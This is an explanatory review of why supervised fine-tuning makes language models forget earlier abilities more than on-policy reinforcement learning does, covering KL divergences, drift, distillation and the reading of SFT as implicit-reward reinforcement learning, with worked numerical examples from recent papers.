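# Making supervised fine-tuning behave more like on-policy learning

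## Supervised fine-tuning, on-policy learning and forgetting

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the standard way to adapt a language model to a new task. Developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers worth imitating, and train the model to raise the probability of those answers. The method is simple and needs no other data, but it often damages abilities the model already had. For example, a model trained on chemistry questions may get worse at writing code. This loss is called forgetting. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers it writes itself, reportedly causes less forgetting, and a number of newer methods try to bring that benefit to training on demonstrations.

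### Token probabilities and the SFT loss

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given everything written so far, the network computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an answer, $y_t$ for its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that, and $\theta$ for the network's weights. The probability of the whole answer is a product:

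$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \pi_\theta(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \times \cdots$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ denotes the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a model viewed as a probability distribution over answers. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is easier to compute with. For example, a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.04 and a log-probability of about −3.2.

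For a demonstration with answer $y^*$, the SFT loss is the negative of that log-probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Training changes the weights in small steps that lower this loss, so every step raises the probability of the demonstrated token at each position. *Course Prereqs*, Lambert's primer on the mathematics of language-model training, notes that only the answer's tokens enter the loss, while the prompt supplies context. Improbable tokens contribute the most, and in the example the token with probability 0.1 accounts for 2.3 of the 3.2. The upward push on a demonstrated token's logit is one minus the token's current probability, which is 0.9 for that token and only 0.2 for the token with probability 0.8. The push is therefore largest where the demonstration differs most from what the model would have written.

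The earlier tokens to the right of the bar in the formula always come from the demonstration, so the model never predicts a token from its own output.

### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward $R(x,y)$, a number for how good an answer is. A program might give 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. The aim is to maximise the average reward of the answers that the model itself samples:

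$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

An answer sampled during training is a rollout. Sampling a token is a discrete choice, and ordinary differentiation cannot pass through it. The way round is an identity, $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which turns the gradient of the average into an average that one can estimate from rollouts:

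$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[A(x,y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

This is the policy gradient. The advantage $A$ is the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a negative one less likely.

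Suppose the model writes four answers to an arithmetic problem and one is right. The average reward is 0.25, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The update makes the right answer more likely and the other three less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, works roughly this way, with some rescaling. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the update, which is a serious limitation when the task calls for facts the model has never seen.

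### Three differences

In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the gradients of both methods in the same notation. Both are weighted sums of gradients of log-probabilities. SFT takes its answers from a dataset and always gives them a weight of one, while reinforcement learning samples answers from the model and weights them by a score that can be negative.

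The source of the training answers determines which texts the update acts on. SFT may train the model to produce an answer that it would almost never give. Reinforcement learning only reweights answers that the model has just produced, which were already reasonably likely.

SFT and reinforcement learning also differ in how detailed their feedback is. SFT provides a target for every token, while reinforcement learning usually provides one number for the whole answer, and GRPO-style algorithms give every token in that answer the same advantage. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a model that wrongly answers "21" to an arithmetic problem. The reward shows that the answer is wrong, but not whether the model made a mistake in the order of operations or in the arithmetic.

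SFT and on-policy learning also differ in how they treat bad answers. In on-policy learning, a negative advantage lowers the probability of a particular mistake. SFT has no such term. It lowers the probability of every token other than the demonstrated one, since probabilities must add up to one, so good paraphrases lose probability along with errors.

Any of these could explain why reinforcement learning forgets less, if it does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, identify two candidates: the source of the answers and the presence of negative examples. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, object that the usual comparison changes the objective, the density of supervision and the optimisation procedure along with the source of the answers. Simply comparing SFT with reinforcement learning therefore cannot show which of them is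 responsible.

### On-policy, off-policy and compounding errors

Training is on-policy when the answers come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else. Reinforcement learning as described above is on-policy, and SFT is off-policy.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) classifies answers from earlier versions of the same model as off-policy, because training has changed the model since it wrote them. They remain off-policy even if a teacher scores them again. So if a model writes a thousand answers and then runs SFT on the correct ones, it is training on its own outputs, but after the first few updates it is no longer learning on-policy. In practice, procedures vary in how close they come to on-policy learning. Some sample new answers at every step, others once per pass through the data, and others only at the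 start.

The classic argument for on-policy training comes from imitation learning, which trains machines to copy an expert's actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies problems such as steering a car in a racing game. A learner trained only on the expert's driving sees only examples where the car is in the middle of the road. Once it drifts towards the edge, it is somewhere the expert never went, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, and the errors compound.

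They state that if the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the expert visits, it can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes in expectation over $T$ steps of acting on its own, rather than the hoped-for $T\varepsilon$. They also cite an example close to SFT, in which a predictor trains with the correct previous output as its input but receives its own previous output at test time. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a sequence of 100 steps, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes rather than 0.1, because a slip persists until a second slip happens to undo it.

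Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, records the states it reaches, asks the expert what to do in them, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. The extra loss then grows in proportion to $T$, provided the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes with little added loss.

The frequent citations overstate how clearly this carries over to language models. The quadratic bound describes a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reanalyses imitation with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. It proves that, for a deterministic expert and a learner that uses the same weights at every step, the error need only grow linearly with the length of the task, and that querying the expert on-policy cannot improve on this without further assumptions. Quadratic growth can return when the expert's choices vary at random, even for on-policy learners. The main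 results also assume that the learner can represent the expert exactly, which may well not be true of a small model copying a much larger one.

Compounding errors would explain why SFT does poorly on the new task, especially when answers are long, but not why it should harm performance on old tasks. An argument that on-policy training prevents forgetting therefore needs some other mechanism.

### Distillation and the two KL divergences

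Distillation trains one model, the student, with guidance from another, the teacher. In the simplest form, the teacher generates answers and the student does SFT on them. Another form trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, so the student also learns which alternatives the teacher gave nearly as much probability. Both forms can use text generated by the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token, which combines the per-token feedback of SFT with reinforcement learning's use of the student's own samples.

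Matching probabilities requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it is not symmetric. With $p$ for the teacher and $q$ for the student:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Forward KL averages the log-ratio over the teacher's probabilities, reverse KL over the student's. Both are zero only when the distributions agree.

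Take a prompt with two possible answers. The teacher gives them 0.5 and 0.5, and the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

- forward KL is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$ nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms);
- reverse KL is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$ nats.

The student assigns too little probability to an answer the teacher gives half the time, and forward KL penalises this more than reverse KL does. If the student's probabilities shift further, to 0.99 and 0.01, forward KL rises to 1.61 but reverse KL only to 0.64. As the second answer's probability approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL never exceeds about 0.69.

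The penalties swap when the roles are reversed. If the teacher gives the two answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the student gives each 0.5, reverse KL is 1.61 and forward KL is 0.64. Reverse KL is higher here because the student puts half its probability on an answer the teacher almost never gives. Forward KL is called mode-covering because it pushes the student to cover everything the teacher does, while reverse KL is called mode-seeking because it lets the student concentrate on one of the teacher's answers and leave out the rest.

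*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) connects the two directions of KL divergence to the two kinds of training. If $\pi^*$ is the distribution that the demonstrations come from, the average SFT loss equals the forward KL from $\pi^*$ to the model plus the entropy of $\pi^*$, which training cannot change. So SFT minimises forward KL. For reinforcement learning, the paper uses the common objective of reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the initial model $\pi_0$, which is meant to keep the policy close to that model. The optimal policy under this objective is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$, which is the initial model's distribution tilted towards rewarded answers. Maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising reverse KL to this tilted distribution.

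On-policy training and reverse KL are separate choices. The source of the answers determines which partial texts the student trains on, and the KL direction determines how to compare teacher and student at each of them, so Piskorz and colleagues could test all four combinations. In the experiments of *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), forward KL raised the student's entropy (how widely it spreads its probability) and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model had written the text. Switching from the teacher's texts to the student's also raised entropy, but this effect was two to three times smaller.

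### Measuring forgetting

Experimenters measure forgetting by testing the model before and after training on tasks it did not train on. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, let $\mathcal{A}(\pi, \mathcal{T})$ be the accuracy of model $\pi$ on task $\mathcal{T}$. With $\pi_0$ the initial model, $\pi_T$ the trained one and $\mathcal{T}'_1, \dots, \mathcal{T}'_M$ the old tasks,

$$\text{new-task gain} = \mathcal{A}(\pi_T,\mathcal{T}) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_0,\mathcal{T}), \qquad \text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[\mathcal{A}(\pi_0,\mathcal{T}'_j) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_T,\mathcal{T}'_j)\right]$$

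Typical old tasks are MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge), IFEval (following explicit instructions) and HumanEval (writing short programs). *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) averages these three with tests of common sense, truthfulness and pronoun resolution. Chen and colleagues add mathematics and two safety tests, arguing that fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour. Measurements of forgetting are therefore not directly comparable between papers that use different tests.

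The average can also hide forgetting, because a five-point loss on safety and a five-point gain on mathematics cancel out. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) argues that knowing one fact does not make up for losing another. It counts the individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after, then corrects the count for guessing. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80 to 70 per cent, the paper's formula estimates that the model answered 6.7 per cent of the questions correctly by guessing before training, and that 2 per cent of all questions would change from right to wrong by chance alone.

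A drop in score, even after correction, does not necessarily mean that a model has lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe coding models that respond to a question about a US president and then continue into program code. The answer is sometimes inside the code, where the scoring software has trouble finding it. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduces the problem. Part of what such a model has lost is the tendency to answer in the expected form. This may be just as bad for a user, but it is probably easier to repair than lost knowledge.

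Whatever the test suite, a figure for forgetting means little without the new-task gain next to it. A learning rate of zero, for example, gives perfect retention because the model never changes. Looking only at the new-task gain is an easier mistake to make. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) used SFT to train a seven-billion-parameter model to choose the right software tool for a request. Two of their configurations ended 1.03 percentage points apart on the new task and 9.27 points apart on the old ones. Anyone who selected by the new task alone would have picked the configuration that forgot more, and might have blamed SFT for the forgetting. Researchers disagree about how much of the reported forgetting comes from such settings. A fair comparison trains each method under many settings and plots gain against retention, as the experiments in *RL's Razor*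 do, then compares the methods' retention at the same gain.

### What the methods are after

Even if reinforcement learning retains more, it often can't be used because nobody has a reward. It is much easier to collect good legal memos, for example, than to write a program that scores them. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is an old idea, but Shenfeld and colleagues note that it has required strong assumptions about how the expert behaves and has scaled poorly. Reinforcement learning also can't easily reward an answer that the model never samples. Thinking Machines Lab faced this problem with a company's internal documents, where the model's chance of producing the relevant tokens could start at zero. SFT can teach a model such material, but the model may forget some of what it learned before.

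The methods thus all address whether a model can learn from a fixed set of demonstrations, including things it could not have produced itself, and still keep as much of its earlier ability as reinforcement learning is said to preserve.

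## Why a model's own samples might protect its old abilities

The case for making SFT more on-policy is an argument with two premises:

1. The further training moves a model's output distribution on the new task, the more the model forgets.
2. Training on the model's own samples finds solutions that move this distribution less.

If both are true, SFT should forget less as it becomes more on-policy. Most of the support comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld and colleagues) and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen and colleagues). Both found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, but they explain it differently.

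Forgetting would be expected to follow drift in the model's outputs on the old tasks, because that drift limits how much scores can change. It can be measured as the KL divergence, on old-task prompts, between the model before training and the model after it. If scores run from 0 to 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average score on those prompts to the square root of half that divergence. A divergence of 0.02 nats, for example, allows a change of at most ten percentage points. But the premise is about drift on the new task, where no such guarantee applies. In principle, a model could change all its chemistry answers and leave its code untouched. Whether networks behave like this has to be tested by experiment. The answer matters in practice because drift on the new task is easy to measure, whereas nobody can list every old ability of a large model.

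### Forgetting at equal gain

Shenfeld and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no penalty for moving away from the initial model. The SFT runs used the same prompts. For mathematics, they sampled up to 16 answers per problem from the stronger model DeepSeek R1 and kept one with the right result. For chemistry, they did the same with GPT-4o.

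The researchers trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs, then compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new-task accuracy and old-task scores. Under reinforcement learning, old-task scores barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Under SFT they fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large drops. In chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some of the old ability while new-task accuracy was modest, but lost it quickly as accuracy rose further. SFT runs with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off on chemistry.

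### Drift as a predictor

Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so the researchers used a toy task, ParityMNIST, to look for the cause of forgetting. A small network takes an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, any of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 is correct. Many different output distributions therefore achieve perfect accuracy, just as a mathematics problem can have many acceptable written solutions.

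The network first learned this task together with FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and then trained on digits alone. The drop in accuracy on clothing measured forgetting. In one SFT condition, every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit had the label 1. In another, each even digit had a random label of 0 or 4, and each odd digit had a random label of 1 or 5. Reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity.

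Across roughly 500 runs per method, counting checkpoints during training, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, the divergence from the initial model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi$ on new-task inputs. A quadratic fit accounted for 96 per cent of the variance ($R^2 = 0.96$). The two SFT labellings led to different trade-offs between gain and forgetting, but lay on the same curve. Measures of weight change fit forgetting much less well, with $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58, as did changes in internal activations, at 0.52 and 0.55. Swapping the two models in the KL divergence gave an $R^2$ of 0.93, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one direction.

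The fit was weaker in the language models, at 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. That may be right, but the toy task has only one old ability to lose and ten possible outputs, which could also explain its closer fit. Even a good fit doesn't show that drift causes forgetting, since longer or more aggressive training would increase both.

### Why own samples should mean less drift

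The theoretical argument for the second premise is short. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers to a prompt, and $S$ the set of correct answers. Sample from the model and throw away everything incorrect. What remains follows $p(y \mid S) = p(y)/p(S)$. For any other distribution $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S).$$

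The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the term before it reaches its minimum of zero when $q$ equals $p(\cdot \mid S)$. So of all the distributions that are always correct, the distribution of the model's own filtered answers is the closest to the model.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Keeping only its correct samples produces a target distribution with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, which has a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the original model. If a demonstrator always gives the second answer, SFT trains the model towards a distribution 2.30 nats away, even though both targets contain only correct answers.

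With a reward of 0 or 1, each policy gradient step moves the model towards the distribution of its own correct samples. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to the always-correct policy closest to the starting point, provided the set of available policies has a certain geometric shape. They acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet this condition, so the theorem suggests a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result.

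By the same formula, the tendency will help least on questions the model rarely gets right. If the model is right one time in a thousand, $-\log p(S)$ is 6.9 nats, so even the nearest correct distribution is far from the model's current one. Learning facts the model has never seen may require a lot of drift.

To test whether own samples or negative examples were responsible for the lower forgetting, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task:

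| | No negative examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Own samples** | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| **Given answers** | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and does SFT on only the correct ones. SimPO trains the model to prefer the given correct answer to a wrong answer from another model. 1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO, with little drift or forgetting, while SimPO behaved like SFT. This suggests that drift and forgetting depend on where the training answers come from, although the comparison covers only one task and one model.

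### SFT on oracle data

If forgetting depends on drift, SFT on data that minimizes drift should preserve old abilities as well as reinforcement learning does. In ParityMNIST the researchers could compute the ideal label distribution exactly. For each image they took the initial network's probabilities, removed the labels of the wrong parity and rescaled the rest. They then ran ordinary SFT on labels sampled from this "oracle" distribution. At the same accuracy on digits, these networks kept more of their accuracy on clothing than networks trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off between accuracy on digits and accuracy on clothing.

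Neither experiment changed the SFT loss or sampled from the model during training. The problem with SFT therefore seems to come from the answers used for training, which developers can change. They could look for correct answers that are close to what the model would have written anyway. In the 2026 method SDFT, for example, the model is shown the demonstration and then acts as its own teacher.

This is harder in practice than in the toy example. With ten labels, one can list all the correct ones, but nobody could list every good version of a legal memo.

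### *Retaining by Doing*

Chen and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models, two from the Llama 3 family with 1 and 8 billion parameters and two from Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion. They trained each on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. They compared GRPO with two kinds of SFT. One used answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the other, which they call Self-SFT, used correct answers sampled from the initial model before training.

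When trained on MMLU with SFT, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 11.1 points on that task but lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on other tasks. On IFEval, it gained more with SFT than with GRPO (25.2 points against 18.4), but also lost more on other tasks (27.8 points against 3.4). The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less on other tasks after SFT on IFEval, at 5.6 points.

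They then removed parts of GRPO to see what protected the old abilities. Dropping the KL penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models on IFEval. REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimate, learned less but in most cases forgot similarly little. This left on-policy data as the likely cause.

Self-SFT caused severe forgetting, even though it trains on the initial model's own correct answers. By the argument above, these should be samples from the nearest correct distribution, like the oracle's. After Self-SFT on MMLU, the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost after SFT on the larger model's answers. Its KL divergence from the initial model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 under GRPO, so the trained model ended up far from the distribution its data came from. This is plausibly because two epochs on at most five answers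 per prompt taught the model those particular answers rather than the distribution behind them. A learning rate ten times lower reduced the forgetting, but the model then fell short on the target task, even with more epochs. Later work, including a rerun of these experiments and the controlled study by Piskorz and colleagues, attributes much of the difference between methods to learning rate.

In Iterative-SFT, the model writes new answers at the start of each epoch and trains on the correct ones. When Chen and colleagues tested this on the two Qwen models, it matched or exceeded SFT's accuracy on the target task with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. So it may be unnecessary to sample at every step, which takes a lot of compute.

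To see why SFT might not keep old abilities better than on-policy learning does, the researchers simulated a model's old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves on a line. One would expect SFT to keep them better because it minimizes forward KL, which is mode-covering, while on-policy learning minimizes reverse KL, which is mode-seeking.

If the model is a single bell curve, it has to move away from the old knowledge to reach the new task, and forward KL forgets slightly less. By the time overlap with the new curve has risen by 0.9, overlap with the old one has fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. If the model is instead a mixture of two curves, one on the old knowledge and one spare, reverse KL forgets less. Forward KL uses only data from the new task and moves probability from the old curve to cover it, so the old overlap falls by 0.12. Reverse KL moves the spare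 curve to the new task and leaves the old one mostly unchanged. The argument for the mixture as the better analogy is that a language model has many modes.

In the mixture simulation, however, the forward KL run that forgot used a learning rate of 0.15, while reverse KL used 0.01. At 0.01, forward KL failed to learn the new task. Reverse KL also began to forget when the spare curve started further from its target, so even in the simulation, a model's own samples protect old knowledge only when the new task is close enough to what the model already does.

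### Does drift on the new task determine forgetting?

Chen and colleagues tested the KL account on their own models and found a Pearson correlation of 0.52 between drift and forgetting. GRPO drifted and forgot least, as the account predicts, but the kind of SFT that drifted less did not always forget less. For the small Qwen model on MMLU, Self-SFT drifted less than SFT (3.0 against 9.2) but forgot more (14.0 points against 11.9). *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports correlations between 0.22 and 0.54 for models trained on invented news articles, but mostly negative ones for biomedical documents. Each figure is based on six runs, and with so few, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be distinguishable from chance, so this is weak evidence either way.

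A more direct test comes from Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*. They trained models on mathematics and measured how far the predictions moved, both on mathematics and on seven other benchmarks. Some of their methods were forms of on-policy distillation. Results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model include the following, with movement in hundredths of a nat (by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL) and accuracy in percentage points:

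| Method | Movement on mathematics | Movement elsewhere | Mathematics accuracy | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.70 | 2.63 | +9.8 | −4.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.06 | 0.34 | +6.5 | +0.2 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 1.00 | −1.9 | −2.7 |
| Distillation from the SFT-trained model | 7.08 | 1.94 | +2.2 | −2.7 |

Reinforcement learning moved the model nearly seven times as far on mathematics as distillation from Qwen3-8B did, yet it caused no forgetting, while the distilled model lost 2.7 points. Across the experiments, drift on the other benchmarks tracked forgetting more consistently than drift on mathematics did. This is a serious problem for the first premise as *RL's Razor* states it. New-task drift may predict forgetting in comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning, but it does not predict it once the comparison includes other kinds of teacher.

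The last row is evidence against the second premise. That student trained on its own samples throughout, yet it moved almost as far as under SFT because the teacher's signal pushed it in that direction. Training on a model's own samples limits drift when the training signal only reweights them by correctness, but a teacher's signal can change the model much more.

Even reinforcement learning can make a model lose an old skill. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On many tasks outside mathematics, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. In their mathematical analysis, a model first picks a reasoning strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning preserves the model's preferences among the strategies that the training problems reward and suppresses the others.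 If an old task needs one of the suppressed strategies, the model gets worse at that task.

### Circuits

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with either reinforcement learning or SFT. They looked for the model's circuit, the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) it relies on for the task. The initial model's circuit had 297 heads, about half of the total. The reinforcement learning model kept about 68 per cent of these and the SFT model 52 per cent. The reinforcement learning model also did better on old tasks, despite a larger KL divergence from the initial model.

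This result seems to contradict the claim in *RL's Razor* that a model that drifts further forgets more, but it doesn't test that claim directly because the paper defines its KL divergence on the old tasks rather than the new one. The paper also gives no KL values. The result is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, which limits the damage a given amount of drift can do but doesn't imply that drift must do damage. The reinforcement learning run also started from the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

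The circuit explanation needs more support. The SFT model's circuit contained 46 per cent of all heads, so a random selection of that size would include, on average, 46 per cent of the initial circuit, not far below the 52 per cent observed. Either SFT rebuilt the circuit almost completely or the search is noisy. The search also used chemistry questions, so it shows little about the circuits behind the old abilities. The study makes it doubtful that output drift fully explains the loss of old abilities, but it doesn't establish another explanation.

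### Restraining drift directly

Correlations can't show whether drift causes forgetting, but an experiment that limits drift can help. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of facts they already knew and facts they didn't, then tested them on other facts they had known before training. Under ordinary SFT, accuracy on these held-out facts fell about 15 points from its peak as the models learned the new facts. It stayed stable when the training data contained no new facts.

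The researchers then added a penalty on the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the model, taken after one epoch on known facts. With this penalty, held-out accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Final held-out accuracy was 91 per cent, compared with between 78 and 84 per cent for penalties on weight change and other weight-based methods. The KL penalty used no samples from the model. It applied only to the training text, which makes this the best evidence that limiting drift on the new task can protect old knowledge.

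However, the same paper shows that drift alone doesn't determine how much accuracy a model loses. The researchers taught the model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely, which presumably required similar changes to its answers. Held-out accuracy fell by 39 points with a million realistic names, but never by more than 4 points with identifiers.

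Their explanation treats the network as a memory that stores each fact under an internal representation of its subject, the key. For a new fact with key $k_{\text{new}}$ and an old one with key $k_{\text{old}}$,

$$\text{disturbance to the old fact} \;\propto\; \eta \,\langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}} \rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the angle brackets measure how similar the keys are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar keys. A random identifier resembles no real city, so it does little harm. The disturbance changes which answers the model favours. A KL penalty resists exactly that, whereas a penalty on the size of the weight change treats harmful and harmless changes alike.

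This has not worked in every setting. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on financial questions with long reasoning traces. SFT reduced its average score on old tasks from 78.0 to 23.6. Adding a KL penalty at three strengths gave 23.2, 21.3 and 10.6, so the strongest penalty did the most harm, and it also reduced accuracy on the new task. Their penalty used the opposite direction of KL from Kaplan and colleagues' and a much smaller weight, and it pulled the model towards its original version instead of a copy that had already learned the answer format. Any of these differences, or the longer answers, could explain why the results disagree.

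Restricting where the weights could change did work. The method, Subspace Tuning, blocks updates along the directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly and leaves only the weakest 1 per cent free. On the same financial task, the average score on old tasks stayed at or above its starting level, and accuracy on the new task was no lower than with SFT. So constraints on weights can prevent forgetting if they depend on the direction of a change and not just its size. Across training recipes and model sizes, the method also cut drift on general text unrelated to the training task by a factor of two to four. This fits the pattern in *OPDArena*, where forgetting tracked movement outside the new task more closely than movement on it.

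## Supervised fine-tuning read as reinforcement learning with an implicit reward

The experiments so far suggest that SFT damages old abilities largely because of the answers it trains on and how far those answers move the model. Other papers look for the cause in the SFT loss. They describe SFT as reinforcement learning with an implicit reward, meaning a reward that nobody specified but under which SFT's updates would be reinforcement learning updates. If that reward is flawed, developers could correct it and keep training on the same demonstrations.

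The papers that describe supervised fine-tuning this way prove different things. One result is an identity between gradients, another is an inequality between objectives, and another concerns the reward for which a trained model would be optimal. The papers also lead to different changes to the loss, some of which have opposite effects.

### The importance-sampling identity

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from the SFT gradient for a demonstration $y^*$ and rewrite it as an average over answers that the model samples itself:

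$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(y)\, w(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $r(y)$ is 1 if the sampled answer reproduces the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. $w(y) = 1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is an importance weight, a ratio of probabilities that corrects for drawing data from a different distribution. The right-hand side has the form of a policy gradient with reward $r(y)$, where $w(y)$ multiplies each update.

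Suppose a prompt has three possible single-token answers, A, B and C, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the demonstration is C. SFT pushes the three logits by −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9. In the reinforcement learning version, the model samples C one time in ten. The importance weight is then 10, so the push is −6, −3 and +9. The other nine times, the reward is zero and the logits don't change. Averaged over many samples, the push is −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9, the same as in SFT.

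Without the importance weight, the average push would be −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09, which is the ordinary policy gradient for the exact-match reward. It points in the same direction as the SFT gradient but is ten times smaller. Over a whole dataset, this form of reinforcement learning would scale each demonstration's update by the model's probability of giving that answer, so an answer with a probability of one in a million would barely change the model. The importance weight removes this scaling, which allows SFT to teach answers that the model would almost never find by itself.

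### From the identity to a diagnosis

Wu and colleagues identify the importance weight as a key cause of SFT's weak generalisation. They argue that the weight becomes very large when the demonstration has a low probability, which makes the gradients disproportionately large and the training unstable. Since only exact matches earn a reward, the model overfits to them. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, repeat the derivation and call the problem "gradient explosion". Wu and colleagues' remedy, in *On the Generalization of SFT*, is dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which cancels the weight by multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token.

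The identity on its own doesn't support this diagnosis. A large weight comes with a proportionally small chance of sampling the answer, and the two cancel. If C's probability in the example were 0.001 instead of 0.1, its weight would be 1,000 instead of 10, but SFT's push on its logit would be 0.999 instead of 0.9, and that push can't exceed 1. The gradient with respect to the network's parameters may still be large, but not because of the factor $1/\pi_\theta$.

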